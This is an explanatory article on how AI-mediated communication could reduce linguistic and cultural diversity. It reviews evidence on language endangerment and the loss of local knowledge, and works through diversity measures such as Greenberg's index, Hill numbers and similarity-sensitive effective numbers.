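# Measuring the loss of cultural and linguistic diversity when AI mediates communication

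## What would it mean for AI to reduce cultural and linguistic diversity?

Cultural and linguistic diversity is the variety among human communities in language, ways of speaking, custom, knowledge and moral outlook. Parts of it were shrinking long before computers existed. States picked one language for their schools, printers settled on one dialect and its spelling, and people who moved to a city learned to talk like the people there. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025), a position paper on language technology, puts the number of living languages at roughly 6,000, nearly half of them endangered.

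Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on very large bodies of text to predict the next word. More than a billion people now use a handful of products built on them. *AI mediation* is the use of an AI system to help a person write, read, translate, learn or decide. Examples include a nurse asking a chatbot to soften an email to a colleague and a farmer reading the label on a sack of seed through a translation app. The worry is that people who rely on the same few systems could become more alike, first in their wording and perhaps later in their habits and convictions.

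*Homogenization* is a decrease in the differences between people or groups, regardless of any change in the quality of what they produce. For example, a thousand job applications can all improve while becoming more alike. Some researchers use the word only for a model's outputs. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) defines it as the collapse of those outputs towards a norm. Uniform outputs don't make people more alike if users ignore them. Even varied outputs can make two communities more alike if both receive the same range of outputs.

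### Four things that can disappear

A language usually disappears through *language shift*, in which a community stops using its own language and adopts another, though sometimes the last speakers die in a disaster or a war. Shift happens household by household. Parents speak the older language to each other but use the language of the school and the market with their children, and the grandchildren know only a few songs. Speakers often have a good reason to shift. Vanmassenhove notes that they may adopt a dominant language so that more people understand them, and that something valuable is lost even then.

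A language can lose internal variation even while it thrives. In any language, a few words and grammatical constructions are used constantly and most are rare. Vanmassenhove calls the rare forms the language's tail and worries mainly about losing them. Some losses do little harm. Doctors once used "radiogram", "Roentgenogram" and "X-ray" for the same picture, and after the shortest name became standard, they could still express everything they could before. Learners also converge on regular grammatical patterns, which lets speakers build more sentences because they can apply a pattern to words they have never combined. The loss matters when a disappearing form makes a distinction that no other form makes. For example, the French feminine plural *présidentes* is uncommon, but a writer who needs it has no good substitute.

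Practices and local knowledge are another distinct part of cultural diversity. They include how to terrace a slope, ferment a fish, settle a quarrel over water or bury the dead. People pass much of this on by doing it together, and little of it is written down. Practices can survive a community's change of language. Most Irish families gave up Irish for English, yet Irish music and the Irish wake continued in English. Knowledge can also disappear while the language thrives, if grandchildren speak their grandparents' language fluently but no longer know which mushrooms in the forest are safe.

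A value system is a community's sense of what people owe to parents, strangers, God and themselves, and of who has the right to decide. Communities may disagree about all of this even if they are neighbours who share a language, or agree about most of it even if their languages are unrelated. Changes in values are easy to miss when people keep using the same words. For example, two generations may both praise "respect", but the older means obedience and the younger means courtesy.

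Language shift, the loss of rare forms, and changes in practices and values each require different evidence. A census question about the language spoken at home can detect language shift but none of the other changes. Large collections of text show whether rare forms are becoming less common. Researchers have to observe practices, or at least ask people about them, and they study values mostly through surveys. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context that determines which differences count. For example, a set of texts can have a broad vocabulary but convey much the same ideas. A claim that AI "reduces diversity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is becoming less diverse.

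### Differences inside a community and between communities

A claim that AI reduces diversity also has to specify which differences it covers. Differences among members of one community (*within-group diversity*) can increase while differences between communities (*between-group diversity*) decrease, or the reverse.

Imagine two villages of 100 households each, separated by a mountain. Every eastern household bakes flatbread, and every western household makes steamed buns. Then a road opens between the villages. Ten years later, 60 eastern households still bake flatbread and 40 have switched to buns, while 60 western households still make buns and 40 have switched to flatbread.

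| | Before the road | After the road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two households from the same village make different bread | 0% | 48% |
| Chance that an eastern and a western household make different bread | 100% | 52% |
| Share of all 200 households that bake flatbread | 50% | 50% |

Each village has become more varied, and the two have become much more alike. A survey that pooled all 200 households would show no change, because there were 100 of each kind in both periods. Whether the villagers have lost anything depends on what one cares about. An eastern cook who grew up with one kind of bread can now choose between two. But "eastern bread" no longer means much, and a traveller has less reason to cross the mountain.

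Diversity can also shrink within groups while the differences between them persist or grow. When a state teaches every child one standard form of its language, dialects fade inside the country, but the contrast with the language across the border remains at least as strong. AI could plausibly produce this pattern or its opposite. If a chatbot suggested the same fifty dishes to everyone, people in most villages would have more dishes to choose from, but the villages would become more alike. A chatbot that learned one polished version of each national language might make speech more uniform within each language while leaving the languages far apart.

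### Good service to each user and the effect on a population

*Aligned AI* here means AI that reliably does what its users and developers intend and avoids serious harm. Suppose a thousand people ask a fully aligned AI to improve their application letters for the same job. Each letter becomes clearer than the draft and says what its writer wanted to say, but the employer receives a thousand letters with the same structure and many of the same phrases. No applicant has grounds to complain about their own letter, and a safety team that examined the conversations one at a time would pass them all, because the similarity is visible only when the letters are compared.

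The usefulness of a language to one person depends on how many others speak it, so one family's choice of language affects other speakers. Suppose a mother finds an excellent AI tutor that works only in the national language, and she begins to speak that language at home to help her son. He does better at school, but his cousin has one fewer person to talk to in the village language. If most mothers in the village do the same, the language will have no young speakers in thirty years, even though the tutor served the children well and each family had a good reason for its choice.

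None of this proves that the population has been harmed. Some reductions in diversity help people, as when pilots share a working language or hospitals agree on the names of drugs. Rios-Sialer, by contrast, argues that homogenization first harms minorities, who are already poorly represented in the data, and then leaves everyone worse off, because much innovation comes from unusual cases and outlooks. That claim about the value of diversity needs its own defence. Good results for each user don't show whether the population as a whole gains or loses.

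Alignment might add to the sameness. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Rios-Sialer argues that this later training narrows what models produce, often in ways nobody intended, and that too few researchers have asked how to make AI safe without that side effect. Narrower model output would be a reason to look for a similar narrowing among the people who use the models, but showing that would take separate evidence.

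### How AI could act, and on how many people

There are several routes from AI mediation to a change in diversity, and they do not all lead the same way.

- Many people who ask one system for help may receive similar suggestions, and those who accept them come to write, and possibly think, alike.
- When a user specifies nothing, the system still has to choose a language, a spelling, a tone and a set of background assumptions, and a user who leaves these defaults alone takes them on.
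- If a system works better in English or Mandarin than in a speaker's own language, the speaker has a reason to switch whenever the result matters.
- Machine translation can spare people the need to abandon their language in order to be understood, but it can also fill that language with the commonest words and with sentence patterns from the other one.
- Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so forms that were rare to begin with can become rarer in each round, one aspect of what researchers call model collapse.
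- Speech recognition, dictionaries, keyboards and lessons for a small language can give its speakers more occasions to use it.

Earlier technologies also shaped language. Vanmassenhove recounts how the printing press standardized spelling and grammar and raised some dialects above others, and how spell-checkers later favoured the forms they recognized. In her view, language models differ from these earlier technologies because they produce the sentences themselves, so people now hand over the writing as well as the correction.

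Data on use support this only in part. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. The analysis found that two-thirds of writing requests in mid-2025 asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text the user already had, so most of that writing began with words that did not come from the chatbot. Editing can still remove what was particular about a draft, and a tool that edits people's own sentences may shape their habits more than one that writes reports nobody reads closely. The analysis also found that about one message in ten involved tutoring and that over 70% had nothing to do with work. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses in 2026. People therefore use the chatbot to write, learn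 and decide, which covers much of what AI mediation means.

OpenAI and Google each have more than a billion users for their AI products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated September 29, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) gives about the same figure for ChatGPT in early December, up from more than 900 million in February. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, already had over 1 billion monthly users in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

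These totals cannot be added together to give three billion people, because many people use both companies' products and a weekly count is not comparable with a monthly one. Even the ChatGPT figure may overstate the number of individuals. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues, who counted separate logins and, for visitors without an account, browser cookies. One person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could appear twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

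The number of users is also a poor guide to how much of anyone's language passes through AI, because someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who drafts every message with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It is a regularly updated account of what people do with ChatGPT, based on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but it covers only accounts that individuals manage themselves. If a ministry or a newspaper translates its output through a business account, the sample excludes those translations, even though thousands of people may read them.

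### Level, trend and cause

Wide use of AI makes a large effect on diversity possible but does not show that one has occurred. To find out, researchers have to measure the level of diversity, then how it changes over time, and then how much of that change AI caused. People often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of another.

In an imaginary district with its own language, 40% of children speak that language in 2026. This figure is a level, and it doesn't show whether the language is declining, stable or reviving. Earlier surveys found 60% in 2016 and 48% in 2022, so there is a downward trend, provided that the surveys asked the same question. If the first asked which languages a child *knew* and the last asked which one the child *mostly used*, the change in wording may explain some of the fall.

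The district's figure has dropped eight points since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, but it was already falling by two points a year and has kept falling at that rate. The figures therefore show no sign that AI sped up the decline. AI could still have hastened the loss if something else, such as a new school programme, slowed it by the same amount. If the 2026 figure had been 34%, the earlier trend would have left six points of the drop unexplained, and AI would have been one possible cause, along with a new road, cheaper mobile data or the closure of a village school.

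Attributing a loss of diversity to AI therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it. Researchers can compare districts where AI arrived early with similar ones where it arrived later, or run an experiment that randomly assigns who gets an AI assistant. A well-run experiment shows firmly whether AI caused a change, but usually only in a few hours of writing by volunteers. Long-term records of a community cover enough time, but the cause of any change they show remains open to dispute.

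Text from the internet is also hard to interpret because, as Vanmassenhove notes, machine translation already accounts for a substantial portion of the web's multilingual content. If online writing in a language grows more uniform, its speakers may have changed how they write, or they may write as they did before while machines produce more of the pages.

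## What does the loss of languages and local knowledge already look like?

The number of languages in the world probably grew for thousands of years before it began to fall, according to *The rise and fall of language diversity through the Holocene* (Damián Blasi, Claire Bowern and colleagues, *Science*, July 2026). The Holocene is the roughly 12,000 years since the last ice age. Writing appeared only halfway through it, and most ancient languages left no record, so the team had to estimate the number of languages from the size of human groups and of the human population.

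### Twelve thousand years of gain and loss

The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) describes how researchers estimated the number of languages spoken 12,000 years ago. They started with ethnographic data on 171 societies of hunter-gatherers and fishers whose way of life had not changed profoundly through contact with farmers. Such groups have 800 to 1,000 people, according to Blasi in Science Friday's *Researchers identify a ‘golden age’ of language diversity* (2026). The researchers assumed that groups were about as large 12,000 years ago and that each had its own language. With a world population of 4.4 to 7 million at the time, this gives roughly 4,500 to 6,200 languages, with a wider plausible range of 3,300 to 7,800. Today there are about 7,500.

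In Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago*, Bowern compares roughly 5,000 languages for 6 million people at the start with 7,500 languages for 8 billion people now. The average number of speakers per language has therefore grown from about 1,200 to more than a million. The number of languages rises as long as the population grows faster than this average, and falls once the average grows faster. In an invented example, 200 million people with an average of 5,000 speakers per language would have 40,000 languages. If the population then doubled while the average grew tenfold, only 8,000 languages would remain.

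In thousands of simulated paths from the early figure to the present one, the number of languages typically rose for most of the Holocene, peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago and then fell steeply. Farming can explain the rise. It fed more people, villages split, and after 500 to 1,000 years apart the two halves spoke different languages. *Demographic shifts, inter-group contact, and environmental conditions drive language extinction and diversification* (Pacheco Coelho, Haynie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process, in which new languages form when a population outgrows a size limit and splits, or when war, disease or an expanding neighbour breaks up its territory.

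News reports give different figures for the peak number of languages. Scientific American's *Humanity’s ‘golden age’ of language may have occurred 2,000 years ago* gives 20,000 to 75,000, as does Science News. A Reuters story published by FBC News as *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* (2026) gives 30,000 to more than 75,000. The Max Planck Society gives only "tens of thousands", as does the paper itself in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Scientists Uncover Lost ‘Golden Age’ of Languages That Ended 1,000 Years Ago*. The method probably can't support a more precise figure. Some reports also put the peak at ten times today's number, which fits only the top of the range. The tenfold increase in the Max Planck statement starts from the early Holocene figure, so it implies a peak of about 45,000 to 62,000.

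The timing of the decline suggests that large states contributed to it. Blasi suggests that iron weapons, the plough and domesticated horses allowed some groups to control far more territory than before. Their neighbours may have died in massacres, adopted the conquerors' identity and language, or retreated to poorer land and merged with other groups to survive. The model cannot show which of these happened, or which empires were responsible. European colonialism later replaced languages on an enormous scale, but on this account it sped up a decline already under way.

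This history contradicts two older views described in McCall's *Agriculture Helped Language Diversity Flourish — Then Contributed to Its Decline*. The first is that the number of languages peaked before farming and has fallen ever since. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, for example, cites an estimate of 12,000 to 20,000 languages before agriculture spread, at least twice the new central figure. The second is that the number stayed roughly level until colonial expansion began about 500 years ago.

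Not all linguists accept the new account. Lyle Campbell of the University of Hawaii told Scientific American that it may be on the right track but is "highly speculative", because nobody can establish how large ancient language groups were or how farming changed them. Johanna Nichols of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that neighbouring communities spoke separate languages. Their speech may have changed gradually from village to village, with each understanding the next, in which case the number of languages depends on where a linguist divides them.

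The Max Planck Society reports that the rise and fall persisted under many alternative assumptions. Still, every simulation assumes one language per foraging group. The two fixed points are also both in the thousands, so the whole peak lies in a period with almost no direct evidence. It is plausible that the decline began before colonialism, but the number of languages lost is very uncertain.

If the account is right, today's languages are also an unrepresentative sample of those that have existed. Languages survived when their speakers expanded, regardless of their grammar. A sound or construction may be common today because the people who used it succeeded in war or farming, and linguists who explain it by ease of learning could be mistaken.

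### How a language dies while its community lives on

Languages usually disappear through language shift, in which speakers switch to another language. Governments have sometimes forced this shift by removing children from their parents and punishing pupils for speaking an Indigenous language. In other cases, people shift because schools, employers and markets all use a different language, or because their family moves to a place where nobody else speaks theirs.

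Lewis and Simons (2010), in *Assessing Endangerment*, build on the work of the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman to describe how languages are lost. Speakers come to expect a particular language in a particular setting, such as prayer, a market stall or a council meeting. As another language takes over these settings one by one, parents begin to doubt that the old one will be of much use to their children. The loss of settings therefore comes before the loss of speakers. A language's survival depends on *intergenerational transmission*, meaning that children learn it from older speakers as a first language.

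Fishman devised an eight-level scale of this disruption. Lewis and Simons expanded it to thirteen levels, from languages used in international business to languages that nobody still considers their own, and called it the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS).

| Level | Label | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | International | People use the language across borders for many purposes |
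| 1 | National | Schools, workplaces, mass media and government use it nationwide |
| 2 | Regional | Local and regional media and government services use it |
| 3 | Trade | Local people and outsiders use it for work |
| 4 | Educational | Public schools teach people to read and write it |
| 5 | Written | All generations speak it, and parts of the community write it |
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it, and children learn it as their first language |
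| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents speak it among themselves, but none pass it on |
| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents still speak it actively |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | Only grandparents or their elders speak it, and they have little chance to |
| 9 | Dormant | It has only symbolic use, but a community still identifies with it |
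| 10 | Extinct | Nobody identifies with it any longer |

Many communities find labels such as "moribund" and "extinct" distressing. They prefer to call a language with no living first-language speakers a *sleeping language*, because people may still revive it.

The important boundary is between levels 6a and 6b. Levels above it measure how much schools, media and governments support a language, while levels below it measure how far transmission between generations has broken down. To place a language below the boundary, a researcher identifies the youngest generation that can use it for full social life in a variety of settings, which takes more than understanding one's grandmother or knowing some songs.

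Once parents stop passing on a language, it moves down the scale simply because its speakers grow older. If its youngest speakers are 25 today and none of them speaks it to their children, the language is at level 7. In thirty years the youngest speakers will be 55, many of them grandparents, and the language will be at level 8a. Thirty years later they will be 85 and will have few people left to speak it with. The community may grow and prosper in the meantime. Bromham's review *Language endangerment* (2023) reports that the number of first-language speakers of Bardi, an Australian language, fell for more than a century while the Bardi population was growing.

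The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's prospects. About 650 people speak Neko, all in one village in Papua New Guinea, but the children learn it, so the language is not endangered. Domari has more than 250,000 first-language speakers across the Middle East and North Africa, but it is severely endangered because most of them are elderly.

Even a good scale misses some changes. One major catalogue lists Fanagalo, a language of southern African mines and markets, as extinct because it has never had first-language speakers, though workers in several countries use it every day. In some Australian communities, younger people speak new languages such as Gurindji Kriol, which blend the traditional language with others and add features found in none of them. A linguist who follows only the traditional language records a loss, even though a new language may have emerged.

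### Neighbours, roads and schools

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) conducted the most thorough global study of the factors associated with language endangerment. They placed 6,511 languages, more than 90% of all spoken ones, on a version of EGIDS. They classed 37% of the languages as threatened or worse (6b or below), and 13% of that group were sleeping. They then tested which of 51 variables best predicted a language's level. These included its number of speakers, its legal status, the languages around it, schooling, income, roads, farmland and climate.

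The main difficulty is that languages are not independent cases. Bromham gives the example of polysynthetic languages, which express in one word what takes a sentence in English. Some linguists have suggested that these languages are especially prone to decline, but most of them are in North America, where colonial governments brutally suppressed Indigenous languages. Counting each language as separate evidence would show a link between long words and endangerment even if word structure had no effect. Bromham and colleagues therefore accounted for how closely languages are related and how near they are to each other, and measured what each variable predicted beyond its overlap with the others. They selected variables using one part of the data and tested the model on the rest.

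Five factors predicted language endangerment across the world. The strongest was the number of first-language speakers, with languages that have fewer speakers tending to be more endangered. Languages also tend to be more endangered in regions where many others are endangered, in areas with denser roads, and in countries where people spend more years at school. Languages that border or overlap with more local languages tend to be less endangered.

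Bromham and colleagues found no sign that languages on islands or behind mountains are safer than others, which counts against the common assumption that contact itself kills small languages. Communities that deal with several neighbours often become multilingual and keep their own language too. In McCall's article, Bowern notes that more than half of the world's people are multilingual, so a widespread language can gain speakers without another losing them.

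Roads seem to matter for a different reason. They connect remote villages to larger towns, government offices and employers that use a dominant language. Villagers leave for work, and outsiders come in. Bromham and colleagues found no similar link with income, urbanization or changes in land use, so the pattern does not simply reflect economic development. It is still a correlation, because roads are not placed at random, and a government that builds one may open a police post and a school in the same year.

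The evidence on schooling is suggestive but coarse. Reliable figures exist mostly as national averages, so the global analysis assigns every language in a country the same number of school years and cannot compare children who attended school with neighbours who did not. A smaller study in a remote Indigenous community in northern Australia found that people with more years of schooling used fewer elements of the Indigenous language, across all generations. *What is the future of the world's linguistic diversity?*, the researchers' plain-language account of the global analysis, stresses that this doesn't make education bad for speakers of small languages, and much depends on which language is used in the classroom.

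Laws alone did not appear to help. Languages with official status were not significantly less endangered, and neither were those in countries with a policy of minority-language education. Such policies can differ greatly. The United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968 mainly used children's home languages as a bridge to English. China's autonomy law of 1984 promotes both regional languages and Mandarin, but some areas lack teaching materials and others favour Mandarin. A single variable for all such policies could easily miss the effect of a good one.

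Similarly, whether English or another world language was official in a country did not predict whether the country's languages were endangered. Many families have given up their language for English, so the finding means only that knowing a country's official language is little help in identifying which of its languages are endangered.

The best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment, about as much as comparable models explain for animal species. The rest reflects local circumstances, chance and history that no global dataset contains. A language may have few speakers today because of a massacre in 1880 or a boarding school that punished children for speaking it in 1950, but current figures for roads and income would not show either. In Africa, languages surrounded by more pasture or cropland tend to be more endangered, perhaps because hunter-gatherers adopt the languages of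 neighbouring herders and farmers.

### The projection for 2100

Bromham and colleagues also estimated that, without intervention, at least 1,500 languages will have no first-language speakers by the end of the century. Press reports often cite this figure without explaining that it is based mostly on the ages of people now alive.

For each language whose transmission is already weakening, the team took the current number of speakers and used the language's endangerment level to infer which generations they belong to. They then used data on the population's age structure to calculate how many of those speakers would still be alive in a given year. If the youngest speakers of a language were 30 in 2021, they would be 109 in 2100. Unless someone younger learns it as a first language, it will have no first-language speakers left by then. The team borrows the term *extinction debt* from conservation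 biology for losses that are already on their way even though the last speakers are still alive.

This explains why the projection is much higher than the present rate of loss suggests. Blasi puts the current rate at three or four languages a year, and other estimates are as high as one a month. At four a year, about 320 languages would be lost in eighty years. Bromham and colleagues expect the rate to at least triple within forty years, as the remaining speakers of languages that fewer children are learning die.

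The 1,500 probably include languages that already have no living first-language speakers. The paper's percentages imply that the dataset contains about 310 such languages, and the paper describes only "the majority" of the 1,500 as still having first-language speakers. If all 310 are among the 1,500, new losses would come to roughly 1,200, or about fifteen a year.

Two simplifications push the estimate in opposite directions. The projection treats every language that children now learn reliably as safe, although some will surely begin to decline before 2100. It also assumes that no community restores transmission. Bromham and colleagues mention Alutiiq in Alaska, which their model predicts will become more endangered, although its community has started a revitalization programme. They present the figure as what would happen if nobody acted. Adding expected changes in climate and land use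 made little difference to the figure, and the team had no adequate global forecast for schooling.

### Why the catalogues disagree

Nobody knows exactly how many languages there are. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a reference work by the Christian organization SIL, lists 7,170 living languages. The academic catalogue Glottolog gives 7,674 as of March 2 in *About Languoids* (2026). According to Fluent in 3 Months' *How Many Languages Are There in the World?*, UNESCO's inventory has 8,324.

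The totals differ partly because the catalogues count different things. Ethnologue's figure covers languages still in use. Glottolog's covers spoken languages that a community has traditionally used as its first language, so it leaves out signed languages. UNESCO's includes signed languages and some languages that nobody uses any more. The totals also depend on whether two similar ways of speaking are classed as dialects or languages, and no general rule settles that.

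Estimates of the endangered share differ even more. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) reports that 3,193 of 7,159 languages, or 44%, are endangered, and cites Ethnologue for a further 337 dormant and 454 extinct languages. When Bromham compared the catalogues in 2022, the endangered share was 43% in Ethnologue and 63% in Glottolog. The catalogues use different scales and evidence, and they contradict each other on some languages. For example, Ethnologue classed Bahing, in Nepal, as stable, while Glottolog classed it as nearly extinct.

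Counts of signed-language users are also uncertain. Ethnologue records zero first-language users for half of the signed languages it lists, often because nobody has counted them. Ho Chi Minh City Sign is one of these, although another project estimates that it has 45,000 signers.

All these percentages also group languages in very different positions. "Endangered" usually begins at level 6b, where many parents still pass the language on, and extends to languages with three elderly speakers in different towns. The share would be much smaller if it included only languages that no child is learning.

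The catalogues do not show a trend either. Ethnologue listed 6,909 living languages in 2009 and 7,170 in 2026, even though languages disappeared throughout those years, because its editors were identifying or separating languages faster than they were removing them. The 2009 edition was the first in over fifty years to show a fall, with 91 languages newly recorded as having no known speakers, but Lewis and Simons warned that some of those losses were older because reports arrive late. To see whether decline is speeding up, researchers need repeated observations of the same languages, which are rare. Bromham notes that an earlier study of falling speaker numbers could include only 9% of the world's languages. Linguists have proposed other measures of change, such as an index that tracks shares of speakers over time.

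### What disappears along with a language

Evidence about practices and knowledge is much thinner. Many customs leave no trace, so researchers often use languages as a stand-in for cultures. In their *Science* paper, Blasi and colleagues infer that cultural traits passed on in the same way as languages "have also undergone a recent mass extinction", because children tend to learn a language together with marriage customs, religious practices and ideas of kinship. That is a reasonable guess about the past, but they did not count any customs, and some probably outlived their languages, as Irish music did.

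Medicinal plants offer a more direct test, because botanists and anthropologists have long recorded who uses which plant for what. In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021), Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte compiled such records for 3,597 plant species and 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. They counted 12,495 pairs of a plant and a broad type of medical use, such as treating the digestive system. More than 75% of these pairs appeared in the records of only one language.

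They then found that most of the plants with such unique uses were not threatened, but most of the languages were. They concluded that losing languages endangers medicinal knowledge more than losing plant species does.

The 75% figure needs some caution because a use counts as unique if it is recorded in only one language, and the records are incomplete. Suppose three neighbouring peoples all treat stomach pain with the same bark, but a botanist has visited only one of them. The remedy will look unique even though all three use it. The broad categories can also hide differences, since two peoples who use the same leaf for different digestive complaints count as sharing a use. More fieldwork could therefore raise or lower the figure, though missing records seem to be the larger problem. The figure also includes remedies whether or not they work.

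The study also doesn't establish the causal link implied by "triggers" in its title. It shows that unique knowledge and threatened languages occur together at one point in time, but it did not follow families through a change of language to see which remedies they forgot. Some grandparents will teach the same cures in Spanish or English. Others may find that nobody wants to learn them in any language because the next town now has a clinic, in which case the knowledge would have faded even if the language had survived. Separating these cases would require repeatedly testing the same communities on both their language and their knowledge of plants.

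If a botanist has recorded a remedy, the fact that people used it will survive, but a database entry seldom includes how to find the plant, when to cut it or how much to give a child. Many communities don't have even that record. Bromham and colleagues expect that 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by 2100, and about a third of these have little or no documentation. Whatever their speakers know and have told nobody else could disappear without any outsider learning that it existed.

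## How can diversity and its loss be put into numbers?

The simplest measure of diversity is a count of types, such as the number of languages in a country. Ecologists call this *richness*. Bromham and colleagues' projection for 2100 uses this measure. A count needs little data, but it changes only when a language gains its first speaker or loses its last. If a language falls from 50,000 speakers to five, richness stays the same.

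### From a count to an effective number

In 1956 the American linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed an index that takes account of how many people speak each language. It is the chance that two people picked at random from a population speak different languages. If a language's share of the population is p, the chance that both people speak it is p × p. Adding these chances for all the languages and subtracting the total from 1 gives the index:

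Greenberg's index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₛ²)

Here, s is the number of languages. The index is 0 when everyone speaks the same language and approaches 1 when there are many languages of equal size. *Global Linguistic Diversity* (Essfors, 2025) notes that ecologists arrived at the same formula independently and call it the Simpson index. The formula also gave the 48% chance, in the earlier example of the two villages, that two households from one village make different bread.

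In a hypothetical district, 70% of people speak the national language and 10% speak each of three local languages. A generation later, 91% speak the national language and 3% speak each local one. The number of languages is still four, but Greenberg's index has fallen from 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.48 to 1 − (0.8281 + 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0009) = 0.17.

The index can make a large loss of diversity look small. A country with 100 equally common languages scores 0.99, and one with ten scores 0.90. If the first country lost 90 of its languages and the remaining ten were equally common, its score would fall by only 9%.

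An *effective number* avoids this problem. It is the number of equally common types that would give the same score as the observed mix. If s languages are equally common, their squared shares add up to 1/s, so dividing 1 by the sum of the squares gives s. When the country goes from 100 equally common languages to ten, its effective number falls from 100 to 10. In the imaginary district, it falls from 1/0.52 = 1.92 to 1/0.8308 = 1.20. The district used to be about as diverse as a place with two equally common languages, and is now close to a place with only one.

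This is one of a family of effective numbers that the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. The general formula is:

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₛ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The number q, called the order, sets how much rare types affect D, with a higher q giving them less influence (Tom Leinster, *Entropy and Diversity*, 2020). At q = 0, every share becomes 1, so D is the number of types. At q = 2, D is the number calculated above. The formula doesn't work at q = 1 because it would require dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1, D approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a random draw is. As q grows without limit, D approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

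| Order | What it reflects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | Number of languages, whatever their size | 4 | 4 |
| q = 1 | Each language in proportion to its share | 2.56 | 1.49 |
| q = 2 | Mainly the common languages | 1.92 | 1.20 |
| q → ∞ | Only the largest language | 1.43 | 1.10 |

The measured size of a loss can depend heavily on q. *The Index of Linguistic Diversity* (Harmon and Loh, 2010) cites Ethnologue figures in which more than 94% of the world's people speak one of the 389 largest languages, while the rest speak about 6,500 others. Suppose all the smaller languages disappeared and their speakers joined the large ones in proportion to size. The number of languages would fall by 94%, but the effective number at q = 2 would fall by less than 12%, because the small languages contribute almost nothing to the sum of squared shares.

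Both figures are correct, because the count reflects the loss of languages and the figure at q = 2 reflects that most people would go on speaking as before. Essfors therefore recommends plotting D over a range of q, as a curve called a diversity profile. The curves of two places can cross. In Essfors's data, Europe has fewer languages than any other inhabited continent, yet ranks second at high q because German, French, Italian and several others have similar numbers of speakers. Oceania has more than a thousand languages but ranks last at high q, since 63% of its people in the data speak English.

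### Related languages

The effective numbers above treat Danish and Norwegian as no more alike than Danish and Mandarin. Greenberg saw this problem and proposed a second index that weights each pair of languages by their resemblance. In 2012 Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a general version, which extends the whole family of effective numbers in the same way. It uses a similarity z for every pair of languages, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The calculation begins by finding how ordinary each language is:

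aᵢ = zᵢ₁p₁ + zᵢ₂p₂ + … + zᵢₛpₛ

This is the average similarity between language i and the language of a randomly chosen person. It is high if language i has many speakers or if many people speak something close to it. The similarity-sensitive diversity is then:

D = (p₁a₁^(q−1) + p₂a₂^(q−1) + … + pₛaₛ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If no two languages have anything in common, aᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula reduces to Hill's. At q = 2, the general formula becomes 1 divided by the average similarity between the languages of two randomly chosen people.

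Suppose 70% of people in a region speak Spanish, 15% speak Asturian and 15% speak Basque. Suppose also that Spanish and Asturian, which are closely related, have a similarity of 0.8, and that Basque, which is unrelated to both, has a similarity of 0 to each. The squared shares add up to 0.535, so the plain effective number is 1/0.535 = 1.87. The similarity-sensitive version adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.168 to that sum for pairs of one Spanish speaker and one Asturian speaker, which lowers the effective number to 1/0.703 = 1.42.

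Now one of the smaller communities shifts to Spanish.

| | Plain effective number (q = 2) | Similarity-sensitive number (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shift | 1.87 | 1.42 |
| Asturian speakers shift to Spanish | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Basque speakers shift to Spanish | 1.34 | 1.05 |

The plain number falls by the same amount in both cases because the two communities are equally large. The similarity-sensitive number falls only slightly when Asturian disappears but almost to 1 when Basque does, which fits the intuition that losing the only language of its kind removes more variety. The formula measures how varied the region is, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that Asturian speakers lose less than Basque speakers. A community can value its language however many relatives that language has.

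The similarity-sensitive version also helps when it is unclear whether two varieties are one language or two, a problem for every catalogue of languages. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on measuring diversity in science and machine learning, lists properties that ecologists expect of a good measure. One is that merging two identical types should not change the result. Suppose a linguist decides that the region's Spanish is really two languages, each with 35% of the population, although they are practically identical. The plain effective number rises from 1.87 to 3.45, even though nobody speaks differently, while the similarity-sensitive number stays at 1.42.

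Researchers can apply the same formulas to anything that comes in types. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) uses them on the places that appear in AI-generated images. Accounting for similarity between types can only lower the result, so the paper is wrong to state that the plain number is always smaller than the similarity-sensitive one.

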